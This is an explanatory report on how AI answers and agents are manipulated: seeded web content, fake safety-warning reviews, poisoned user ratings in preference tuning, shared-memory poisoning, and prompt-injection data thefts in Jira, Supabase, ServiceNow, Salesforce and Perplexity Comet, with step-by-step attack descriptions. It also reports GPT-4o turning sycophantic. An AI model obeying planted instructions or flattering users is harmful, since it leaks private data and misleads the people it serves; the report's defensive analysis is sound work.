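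The wristband did not exist, so the recommendations could only have come from the planted material. The demonstration shows that seeding can work on commercial chatbots, but not how often it works. It involved only one product, and China Media Project does not report how many questions the reporters asked or how many answers left the wristband out. An invented product is also an unusual case, because it has no real owners to contradict the reviews.

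The sellers claim much more. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could guarantee a top-three place on any AI platform. CGTN (2026), part of the same state media group, reported that some providers offer to plant false information about a client's competitors. Three-month subscriptions cost from 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). The prices and client numbers suggest that a market exists, but they are weak evidence that the service works, since satisfied clients may have ranked well without it.

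There is better evidence that companies try to influence AI answers through Reddit than that they succeed. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that in June 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies were using the forum to influence AI answers. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a moderator later described a thread that began as a request for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from a dose-tracking app. Once the thread had comments, the poster added a link to the app. The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the replies.

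Nobody has published a measurement of whether that thread changed an AI answer. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated what such a campaign could achieve. They ran 460 supplement questions adapted from Reddit through one of their research agents and planted an invented compound in the search extracts. The compound reached the agent for 21.5% of questions and appeared in 10% of reports. That is a lower rate than for most of their other topics, but these answers concern substances that people swallow or inject.

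Reddit told 404 Media that it had spent 20 years detecting manipulation and that it would ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human runs them. It also argued that such marketing can backfire when users notice it. Some machine-written text still gets through. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 520 Reddit pages that AI search engines had cited, and the detector classed 61 as AI-generated. This figure is not a count of planted material, because AI-generated text may be honest and a paid human can write a dishonest post.

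### False safety warnings

A planted review can also influence a model's recommendation by making the alternatives look unsafe. In *Voluntary Servitude* (November 2026), Zendel, Levy and colleagues asked models to recommend providers of ten travel services, including diving centres and taxi drivers. They added fake reviews to a page of genuine ones. The fake reviews accused established providers of serious safety failures and praised an invented competitor. They were addressed to other travellers and contained no instructions to the model.

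On the four models in the main comparison, planted reviews containing safety warnings made the invented competitor the top recommendation for 60.4% of queries. Planted commands did so for 66.0%. Replacing the safety warnings with complaints about unethical conduct lowered the rate to 8.2%, slightly above the 6.8% for reviews that only praised the competitor. Without planted reviews, the rate was 0.7%.

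The answers suggest that the warnings worked because the models mostly ruled out the accused providers as unsafe and then recommended what was left. Developers want this caution, and an assistant that ignored a true report of faulty diving equipment would serve a traveller badly. The attack exploits the fact that the model cannot inspect the equipment and must rely on the reviews alone.

In a wider test of six models, invented comparisons of quality worked better than false safety warnings on four. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted most kinds of planted review and was the only model on which warnings worked best, at 22.5%. The main practical advantage of the warnings is that they pass through filters built to catch commands. One detector let through all of the warnings and 54% of the planted commands, and another let through 78% of the warnings and 16% of the commands.

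The researchers also put a page about fictitious providers on their own website and had four commercial browser agents read it, 20 times for each type of attack. Microsoft Edge with Copilot and Brave's assistant chose the planted provider every time. Perplexity's Comet chose it in 60% of trials and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%. The researchers had opened the page for these agents. In a separate test where software had to find the page first, the attacks succeeded on 1% to 57% of all queries, depending mainly on the search method.

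In the main experiment, a quarter of the reviews on the page were fake, which would be a lot for a busy listing. But four fake reviews among 120 succeeded 74% of the time, almost as often as 32 did (78%). Adding an instruction to look for independent support before rejecting a provider cut the success rate sharply, though the researchers did not test an attacker who anticipated that instruction.

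### What a single confident answer adds

False posts also fool people without AI. Zhang and colleagues describe how one editor of Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade. In 2024, companies were already planting posts on Reddit to rise in Google's ordinary search rankings, according to 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google*. Pew's figures support the objection that little has changed. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit made up 15% of the sources in Google's AI summaries and 17% of those in its standard results.

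An AI answer shows the reader less of its source than a web search does. Anyone who opened the old pizza thread would have seen a silly username and an obvious joke, but the AI Overview presented the joke as a cooking tip. A list of search results also shows the reader competing pages. With a chatbot, "You don't see anything beyond what the system shows you", the Harvard computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju said in Communications of the ACM's *When LLMs Learn to Lie*.

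Models also change the tone of what they read. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* found that AI search systems consistently weakened first-person testimony, which can make one person's experience read like general knowledge. Reddit's own system did this most. Luo and Chen found that appeals to popularity were 1.5 to 11 times as common in answers that recommended an invented brand as in answers that resisted it. Some of the answers recommending the brand also mentioned community discussions that the altered pages did not contain, which made the lie more convincing than the attacker had made it.

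Readers could check the cited source, but few do. In Pew's data, people clicked a link in the AI summary on 1% of visits to search results pages that had a summary. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. Some of this gap may reflect the kind of search, since long queries and questions produce summaries more often. Many people also presumably stopped because the summary had correctly answered their question.

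AI answers can also be safer than a careless search. A model that reads ten pages will usually leave out a false claim found on one of them, and it may identify real phone brands more reliably than the person asking. None of these studies showed the same planted post to one group using ordinary search and another using AI answers, so they don't show how much harm AI answers add. Ordinary search is also a poor comparison when an agent makes the booking itself, because the customer may never see the reviews the agent relied on.

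## 2025: Ratings, suggested edits and saved conversations as inputs

A false forum post influences an answer only if a search finds it. Many services also change as people use them. Votes reorder articles, companies draft help pages from old tickets, assistants keep notes on past conversations, and developers train models on users' ratings. A dishonest user can therefore affect answers to people who ask much later.

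| What a user contributes | What it can change | Evidence of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| "Was this helpful?" votes | The order in which a search returns articles | Plausible from how the products work |
| Suggested edits | The article itself, once staff approve | Plausible; open encyclopedias have had long-lived hoaxes |
| Support tickets | New help articles drafted from them | Plausible from how the products work |
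| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | The model's weights | Successful experiments on small models |
| Conversations and pages saved to memory | Later answers, for one user or a whole team | Successful experiments, and real attempts on personal memory |

### Votes, edits and drafted articles

Suppose 45 of 50 voters (90%) found the coffee shop's current repair article helpful, and 6 of 10 (60%) said the same of an outdated one. Forty dishonest "helpful" votes would raise the outdated article to 46 of 50 (92%). If the shop's search takes this share into account, as Zendesk's does, the outdated article gains an advantage. A filter for suspicious wording would find nothing, because the shop wrote both articles.

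An employee has to approve a suggested edit, but an approved edit is more useful to an attacker than a comment. A false repair number in a comment appears beside a stranger's name, while an approved edit puts the number in the shop's own article. The review is a safeguard only if the employee checks the fact as well as the wording. The hoaxes on Chinese Wikipedia lasted more than a decade even though any reader could have corrected them.

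Help articles drafted from tickets are probably harder to manipulate, because a solved ticket usually contains an employee's reply as well as the customer's claim. A batch of false tickets might get an invented fault into a draft, but false repair advice would probably get in only if staff had repeated it.

### Teaching a model with dishonest ratings

Developers often train a model further on people's judgements of its answers, which is called *preference tuning*. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could exploit this process. They posted the paper in July 2025 and presented a later version at a 2026 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

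The researchers assumed that the attacker could choose what to ask and how to vote, but that only the model could write the answers. The attacker therefore has to get the model to state a false claim and then upvote that answer. GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43% of attempts, and two smaller models did so in 47% and 68%. The researchers used GPT-5 only for this check and did not train it.

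They ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters (another word for weights). They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate approvals and disapprovals. KTO adjusts the model's weights to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

L = average of 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z₀))

| Symbol | Meaning |
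|---|---|
| L | The loss, averaged over all rated answers in the training data |
| f | The vote: +1 for thumbs up, −1 for thumbs down |
| r | The logarithm of how many times likelier the answer is under the model in training than under a frozen copy of the original |
| z₀ | How far the model's answers to that question have moved from the original's overall (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) |
| β | A setting that controls how strongly these changes count, here 0.1 |
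| σ | The logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 |

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so r and z₀ are both zero and the loss is 0.5. If training makes an upvoted answer 20 times as likely, r is about 3. If z₀ is still close to zero, the loss for that answer falls to about 0.43. If the vote had been a thumbs down, the same change would have raised the loss to about 0.57, so training would instead make the answer less likely. The formula doesn't take into account whether the answer is true or who cast the vote.

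The researchers trained the model on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them poisoned. The rest came from a public collection of rated answers, which stood in for feedback from ordinary users. The researchers created the attacker's votes themselves and did not use a live service. One test used a false claim about an invented African animal called a wag. After training, the model had to choose between a statement that treated the animal as real and one that did not.

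| What the attacker could do | How often the model chose the false statement |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before the attack) | 5% |
| Choose prompts and votes | 51% |
| The same, with the test question included in the rated exchanges | 65% |
| Write the training examples directly (privileged access) | 97% |

Each question had two options, so random guessing would pick the false one half the time. A rate of 51% therefore means the model had lost its preference for the true statement, and 65% means it modestly preferred the false one. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a provider that checked only such scores would not have noticed the attack.

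But when the researchers asked open questions about the animal or about fake financial news, the model reverted to its earlier knowledge, even in tests with 5,000 ratings, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. People mostly ask chatbots open questions, so such questions are the more relevant test for false facts.

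The attack was more effective at making the model write insecure code. The researchers rewarded code that skips the check that a website's security certificate is genuine, which could let somebody intercept the connection. With the standard 2,000 examples, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of two-option questions and wrote it in 60% of open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can strengthen a model's existing habits more easily than they can teach it new facts. Programmers sometimes skip this check, so the model had probably seen such code before.

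They also repeated the test with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They call the effects comparable to those under KTO, but the DPO figures are much lower, at 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones. The weakness may not be specific to KTO, but its size seems to depend heavily on the training method.

### Whether this would work on a large provider

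Because a large provider collects far more than 2,000 ratings, Hillel and colleagues tested whether additional ordinary ratings would dilute one person's influence. They used the fake financial news, with between 0 and 1,000 poisoned ratings and up to 10,000 ordinary ones, and found that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. The model chose the fake headline 34% of the time with no poisoned ratings, and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, about 1% of the total.

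Their explanation is that the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do not counteract them. If so, obscure subjects are the most exposed, because few honest customers will rate an answer about one shop's repair number. A false claim about a famous company might attract honest thumbs-down votes that counteract the attack, but the experiment used general-purpose ratings and did not test this.

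Other attacks have needed an even smaller share. *SAFER* (2025) describes experiments from 2024 in which poisoning 0.5% of preference data planted a hidden behaviour, and others that manipulated a model by reversing 0.3% of the preference labels. But Hillel and colleagues point out that attacks on preference data usually assume an attacker who controls both the questions and the answers, and a chatbot's users do not control both.

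Ten thousand ratings is also a small collection. The researchers argue that a larger one would offer little protection, citing a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues that found the number of poisoned samples needed for an attack stays nearly constant as the training data grows. That study mainly concerned pretraining data, so its finding may not hold for ratings.

Providers can also make it harder to get poisoned ratings into the training data. If a provider trains on one rating in a hundred, an attacker has to cast about 10,000 votes for 100 of them to be used. If it counts no more than five votes per account, the attacker needs at least 20 accounts to have 100 votes counted. It could also discard conversations that look contrived. Hillel and colleagues tested none of these measures, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate.

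The researchers trained only models with about seven billion parameters, so the effect of model size is also unknown. They attribute the 34% starting rate to small models' tendency to make things up when a financial question is ambiguous. A larger model might retain its existing knowledge better, or it might learn a false claim from fewer examples.

The attack may therefore be a greater risk for a small business than for ChatGPT. Feedback loops also exist outside the large AI companies. The Access Group's support assistant, for example, can learn from a customer's own confirmation. A company with few customers has fewer honest ratings on any subject and probably fewer people looking for abuse. The experiments did not cover this kind of product either, and a support assistant may save approved answers instead of retraining a model.

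### ChatGPT becomes too agreeable

In April 2025, user ratings helped to change a widely used model, though no attacker was involved. An OpenAI update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

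OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its models. A model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These signals measure correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

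OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, which OpenAI thought may have contributed. The episode therefore does not isolate the effect of ratings, but it is good evidence that they can influence a deployed model. The ratings changed how the model treated people, but OpenAI did not report that they taught it any particular false fact.

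OpenAI's tests did not prevent the release, partly because they also relied on users' approval, which may not reveal a problem that user ratings helped to cause. A small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update.

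Limits on votes per account and searches for fake accounts would not have helped, since the votes were presumably honest. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar problem in ratings of Anthropic's Claude. Users tended to rate conversations favourably even when the conversations could disempower them, for example by weakening their judgement. The researchers caution that each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

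After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. It kept using ratings, which it called a useful signal because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

### One memory for many users

Ratings have no effect until a developer trains a new version of the model, but a saved memory can influence the next request. Some agents store each request and the steps they took to answer it. When a similar request arrives, the agent retrieves a few of these records and uses them as worked examples. If many people share one memory, a record from one person's session can guide the agent's work for another.

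*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user with no special access could poison such a memory through ordinary requests. The attack, MINJA, was meant to make an agent substitute one thing for another, such as returning a different patient's records from the ones requested. The attacker sent 10 or 15 requests for each target, mixed in with 30 or 50 requests from other users.

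| Agent's task | What the attacker tried to swap | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching health records | Patients | GPT-4 | 57.0% |
| Searching health records | Medications | GPT-4 | 90.0% |
| Shopping online | Products | GPT-4 | 77.4% |
| Shopping online | Products | GPT-4o | 98.9% |
| Answering multiple-choice questions | The correct answer and a wrong one | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 68.9% each |

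On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the intended false reasoning, and 76.8% of later requests about the target went wrong. The health and question-answering agents saved every record. The shopping agent saved only the sessions its user found satisfactory, but this gave little protection because the attacker, as the user, could approve the planted record.

The agents began with almost empty memories, which favours the attacker. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the patient test with two smaller models and a memory that already held six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to zero on Llama-3.1-8B. They tested only one pair of patients. They also sent only two poisoned requests, compared with 15 in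 the original study, so a more persistent attacker might have done better.

The subject of the correct records seems to matter more than their number. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of ordinary requests, none of which concerned the targeted patient, medication or product. Increasing these from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1% for patients, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% for medications, and made almost no difference for shopping. In the study by Sunil and colleagues, two records about the right patient were enough to compete directly with the poisoned ones.

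Retrieving more records can therefore help either the attacker or the defender. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, planted passages filled the top places, so retrieving more text let genuine passages in. In the experiments by Sunil and colleagues, the correct records came first. With four poisoned requests, raising the number of retrieved records from three to ten exposed the agent to more of the poisoned records, and the attack's success rate rose to 38% and 27%.

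Many newer memory systems pick out what seems important in a conversation, rewrite it and discard the rest. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemPoison* that this process defeats earlier attacks, but their own attack, designed for such systems, succeeded in up to 95% of cases. One of their settings is a shared workplace assistant that builds a common memory from a Slack or Discord channel, so any member can influence what it later tells the others. In a company the members are colleagues, but a Discord server may be open to the public.

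Shared memory can cause errors even when everybody is honest. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *No Attacker Needed* how information that is valid for one user can produce wrong results for another when an agent ignores whom it applies to. At the coffee shop, an employee might tell the ticket assistant that a wholesale customer gets free repairs. If the assistant saves this as a general rule, it may later promise free repairs to everyone.

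### Strangers' text in a personal memory

Giving each user a separate memory prevents one customer's conversation from leaking into another's, but an agent may still save a stranger's text from a web page or email that it reads for its owner. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested this route on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and excluded memories shared between users. Their attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average, and the agent that saved and retrieved memories more readily was easier to poison. Some of the planted text contained no instruction and looked like a fact worth keeping.

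In a later test, *HEAMS* (2026) ran 360 attacks from the same benchmark against a memory system called MilaMem. Without screening, 60% of the answers followed the poisoned memory. When a language model screened memories both before storage and before use, the figure fell to 11.39%. Screening can also fail badly. In one run by Sunil and colleagues, a trust filter rejected all 23 candidate memories, leaving the agent with none. In another, with a different model, it accepted 82, of which 54 were poisoned, and gave every one of them the highest possible trust score.

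Companies have already tried to plant memories in real assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different attempts by 31 companies, all of them real businesses promoting themselves. Most attempts used "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request that included an instruction to remember the company favourably. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and said the effect varied between assistants and over time as protections changed.

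The sites' operators, not their users, added the buttons, but the buttons could make user-generated content more influential. Microsoft points out that many of these sites also have comment sections or forums. If an assistant's memory lists a site as authoritative, the assistant might also treat what strangers write there as authoritative. Microsoft presents this as a risk and does not report a case.

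Most assistants let users view saved memories and delete any they do not recognise. The effect of a rating is harder to undo once a model has learned from it. OpenAI returned ChatGPT to an earlier version within days because the change in its manner was obvious, but a single false fact about an obscure subject could go unnoticed for much longer.

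## 2025: Support tickets and page comments reach agents with private access

Most of the planted text in the earlier experiments could only change a model's answer. By 2025, companies were connecting language models to customer databases, ticket systems and email accounts, which often also receive messages from strangers. If a model with this access obeys a planted instruction, it can fetch private information and send it to the person who wrote the instruction. Greshake and colleagues had to build mock applications to test this in 2023, but by 2025 researchers could test it on real products.

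Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to data and tools. A program called an MCP server gives the model tools for using one service, such as tools to read and update tickets. A user can connect several servers to the same assistant. Atlassian, which makes the ticket software Jira, released a server for its products in May 2025.

### Three parts of a data theft

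Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argued that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- **Private data:** the agent can read information that the attacker cannot.
- **Untrusted content:** text that the attacker controls can reach the model.
- **External communication:** the agent can send information to a place where the attacker can see it.

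External communication includes more than email. An agent can put private data in a request for an image on the attacker's server, in a link for the user to click, or in a ticket or comment thread that the attacker can read.

The coffee shop's help-centre assistant lacks the first part, because it answers only from public pages. The shop's ticket assistant has all three if it can look up any order and reply without approval.

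Willison recommends avoiding the combination because nobody knows how to reliably stop models from following instructions in text they read. Sellers of filtering products often advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. His post lists 17 cases since April 2023, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. A vendor can do that in its own product, but it cannot protect a user who connects one company's email tool to another company's database.

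The trifecta describes data theft, but planted text can do other harm without all three parts. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of the assistant in a digital bank's app. The testers sent a target €0.02 with instructions in the transfer's description. When the target asked about recent transactions, the assistant could deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's app. The assistant did not have to send data out, because phishing works by getting the customer to act.

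Between June and November 2025, researchers published attacks on five products that do fit the trifecta. All five were demonstrations, not thefts by criminals.

| Product | Who could write the text | Private data within the agent's reach | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian's Jira Service Management | An outside customer submitting a ticket | Internal data open to a support engineer | Into the attacker's ticket |
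| A Supabase database, read through the coding assistant Cursor | A customer using a support form | Every table in the database | Into the attacker's ticket |
| Perplexity's Comet browser | Anyone with a Reddit account | The user's logged-in accounts, including email | In a reply on Reddit |
| Salesforce's Agentforce | Any visitor to a company's web form | Records of potential customers | In a request for an image |
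| ServiceNow's Now Assist | A user allowed to open tickets | Other people's tickets | Into the attacker's ticket |

### Borrowing a support engineer's access

Outsiders can submit requests to a support desk, but normally only staff can look up internal records. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), of the security company Cato Networks, showed how an AI assistant can break that separation in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol*.

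In one demonstration, an outsider submitted a Jira ticket that contained instructions. A support engineer later handled the ticket with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, connected through Atlassian's MCP server. The model carried out the instructions with the engineer's permissions and wrote internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. The outsider never had access to the MCP server, and the engineer was using it for a routine task, summarising tickets.

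Waizel and colleagues also described a longer attack, but only as a scenario. An attacker uses a hijacked partner account to get an agent to add a link to every open issue, and an employee who clicks the link downloads malware. Several more steps must succeed than in the demonstrated attack.

In an undated note to customers that does not mention Cato, Atlassian calls connecting an AI program to Atlassian data "a customer-elected action" and warns that models are highly susceptible to planted instructions. It advises customers to give the model as little access as possible, require a person's approval before any action that changes data, and log what the model does.

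Customers do choose whether to connect an assistant. The approval rule would have applied to Cato's attack, because writing into a ticket changes data, but it would have stopped the attack only if the engineer read the text before approving it. Atlassian's emphasis on customer choice is less convincing as an explanation of where the risk comes from. The company supplies the ticket system that receives strangers' text, the software that stores internal records, and the server that lets a model act on both, so a customer can assemble the whole trifecta from Atlassian's products and a model.

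The problem extended beyond Atlassian's server and support staff. Snyk (2025) describes an August demonstration in which Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs used a malicious Jira support ticket to compromise Cursor, an assistant that programmers use to write code.

### A customer's ticket and the whole database

A July 2025 demonstration by the security company General Analysis also involved Cursor and targeted a database hosted by Supabase. In the scenario, which Willison recounts in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions to copy a private table of integration tokens, which are credentials for connecting to other services. Cursor reads the table and adds its contents to the ticket as a new message, which the customer who opened the ticket can see.

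The database gave each person different rights, as the access-control company Pomerium explains:

- The customer could only create a ticket and add messages to it.
- A human support worker could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables.
- The developer's assistant connected with a special key that could run any command on any table.

The attack worked because the assistant was using the most powerful account in the company when it read messages from the least trusted users. A support worker who fell for the planted instructions could not have carried them out, because support workers had no access to the table of tokens. An assistant with the same rights as a support worker could have listed the tickets but not opened the table.

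In September, Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) accepted the main point, that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards exposes the owner to possible leaks, but disputed three details.

Supabase had received no reports of customers losing data this way, which supports treating the case as a demonstration, though a customer might not notice such a leak.

Supabase also denied that its MCP server "bypasses" row-level security, the database's rules about which rows each user may see. It said the rules stayed in force and that the server in this scenario had run with higher privileges. This is a fair description of the software, but Willison and Pomerium both explain that the developer's key is exempt from those rules, so they placed no limit on what the assistant could read.

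The third objection was that the weakness comes from how language models use tools and is not specific to MCP. Willison agrees about the cause, but objects that MCP encourages people to combine tools and that Supabase's server can supply all three parts of the trifecta by itself.

Supabase recommends "defence in depth", which means using several safeguards in case one fails. Its engineers had wrapped database results in warnings that the model should not obey commands inside them, and had tested the warnings on weaker models to check that those models resisted the attack. They had also experimented with a model that looks for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it, and Supabase concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough".

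Read-only mode protects better against the demonstrated attack, because an assistant that cannot write to the database cannot put stolen data into a ticket. Supabase recommended this setting in its documentation, but both Supabase and Willison warn that read-only access is still risky. The assistant can still read private data, and any other tool the developer connects may provide a new way to leak it.

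Supabase also recommends that developers approve each tool request by hand. It acknowledges that people tire of approving requests, and that part of a request may be off the screen when they approve it.

Its strongest advice is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live records of real customers. Developers can use test databases or anonymised copies instead. This would have prevented the leak, since a test database has no real credentials to steal. But many of Supabase's customers build apps alone by describing them to an AI system, and the company says they work directly on their live databases. An anonymised copy also has limited use for a developer who wants to see today's tickets.

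### One agent enlists another

In the Supabase case, a developer had given one assistant too much power. Splitting the work among several weaker agents does not solve this problem if the agents can call on each other. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run internal services such as IT help desks, and its Now Assist agents can seek help from other agents when they cannot finish a task alone. In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni had found a way to exploit this feature.

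In the main test AppOmni describes, Costello created a user who could open tickets but could not read anyone else's, and had that user open a ticket containing instructions. An administrator then set an agent to work on the ticket. The agent normally read and categorised tickets, but the instructions led it to enlist another agent that could create and update records. As a result, the contents of a ticket the user was not allowed to read appeared in the user's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

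The agents ran with the rights of the administrator who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. Three default settings let one agent enlist another: the available models supported it, agents deployed in the same place automatically joined the same team, and each published agent was visible to the others on its team. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and, where email was set up, to send data out of the company.

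The attacker needed an account that could open tickets, which in many companies only employees have. The attack also worked only when the agents' tools could run without a person approving each step.

ServiceNow told Costello that the system was behaving as intended. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, the company planned no change to the product but updated its documentation to describe the risk more clearly. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* adds that the company emailed customers about it and the feature was still on by default in early 2026.

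AppOmni says that settings customers control made the attack possible, so ServiceNow can reasonably call it a configuration issue. Customers can require approval for powerful tools, or put agents that read strangers' text on a separate team from agents that change records. But ServiceNow chose the defaults, and AppOmni found that many users do not realise that their agents share a team. Costello argues that customers should have to switch the feature on, which would protect companies that do not know about it and keep it available to those that want it.

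CVE-2025-12420, which some accounts attach to this finding, identifies a separate flaw that Costello also discovered and that AppOmni calls BodySnatcher. It let an attacker with no account impersonate any ServiceNow user by supplying that user's email address, and then instruct AI agents as that user. The attacker did not need to plant text in a ticket for somebody else's agent to read.

AppOmni reported BodySnatcher on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record, describes only the impersonation. It includes a January 2026 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that listed no exploitation, but that assessment doesn't cover attacks through tickets. In response to the report, ServiceNow also removed a powerful ready-made agent with the same name as the one enlisted in the ticket test. The removal probably made the ticket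 attack less dangerous too, although customers can still build similar agents.

### A web form and an expired address

Many companies have website forms where visitors leave contact details and describe what they want. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature adds each submission directly to the company's customer database as a "lead", or potential customer. Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, describes how the security company Noma used such a form to attack Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Noma named the attack ForcedLeak.

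Noma submitted a lead form with instructions in the description field, which had room for a long text. The instructions took effect only later, possibly much later, when an employee asked Agentforce about that lead. The agent then followed both the employee's request and the planted instructions. It collected information about other leads and produced an image request that carried the data to a server Noma controlled.

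Salesforce guarded against this by letting its pages connect only to a list of approved web addresses. One address on the list had expired, so anybody could buy it and receive data there. Noma said the theft would have been impossible without the expired address.

Noma also wrote the employee's question, choosing one that would make the agent process the planted text. The question looked like an ordinary business request, so this is not a serious weakness in the demonstration, but the result does not show how often real employees' questions would trigger the attack. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, which reflects the possible damage and how easily an attacker could cause it, not how many companies were attacked.

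Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025. Salesforce acknowledged it three days later, and on September 8 began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its AI agents. Salesforce also regained control of the expired address. By the time Noma published its findings on September 25, Agentforce could no longer send output to untrusted addresses.

Salesforce's patches blocked the route for sending data out, as most of the fixes on Willison's list had done. In its statement, Salesforce described the patches accurately and called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area". It did not claim to have stopped Agentforce from obeying text in a web form. A planted lead would stay in the database after the patch, and Noma advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious instructions.

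A year later, researchers found another way to get data out of Agentforce. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes a set of weaknesses called SalesBleed, which exposed customer data through planted instructions and DNS, the system computers use to find the server behind a web address. According to *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026), a single malicious lead was enough, and it too stayed in the database until an employee asked the AI to process it. Restricting where an agent can send data is still worthwhile, since it stopped the original attack, but an attacker can still get data out if the company misses even one route, including routes that do not look like communication.

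### A Reddit comment and a login code

The attacks on workplace software used an employee's access to one company's systems, but a browser agent can have access to everything its user is logged in to. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an assistant that can open pages, click and type for the user. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* that a Reddit comment could make this assistant act against its user. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

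In the demonstration, a user opened a Reddit thread and clicked a button to summarise the page. One comment contained instructions that human readers would not see at a glance. The assistant then did the following without any further input from the user:

1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read their email address.
2. It started to log in to Perplexity with that address, which made Perplexity email a one-time login code.
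3. It opened the user's Gmail account, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
4. It replied to the Reddit comment with the email address and the code.

Anyone who saw the reply in time could have used both pieces of information to take over the Perplexity account. The same access could in principle have exposed banking or medical sites, though Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated only the account takeover.

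Browsers have long prevented one website's code from reading another's data, which kept Samy's MySpace script away from members' email. Comet's assistant moved between sites as the user would, so this restriction did not apply to it. The commenter did not need to write code or control Reddit.

Perplexity responded quickly, but its fixes proved incomplete:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
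| July 25 | Brave found the flaw and reported it to Perplexity |
| July 27 | Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix |
| July 28 | Brave tested the fix and found it incomplete |
| August 13 | Brave's final test suggested that the flaw was gone |
| August 20 | Brave published its findings |
| After August 20 | Brave found that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported it again |

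The August 13 test could show only that the comments Brave tried no longer worked, not that a reworded one would fail.

Brave had a commercial interest in exposing a rival's flaw and was building a similar feature for its own assistant, Leo. Perplexity's partial fixes suggest it still took the report seriously. Brave's first recommendation was that browsers clearly separate the user's instructions from a page's text. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Willison (2025) replied that nobody had yet found a convincing way to do this, and he expected that agents built into browsers could never be made safe.

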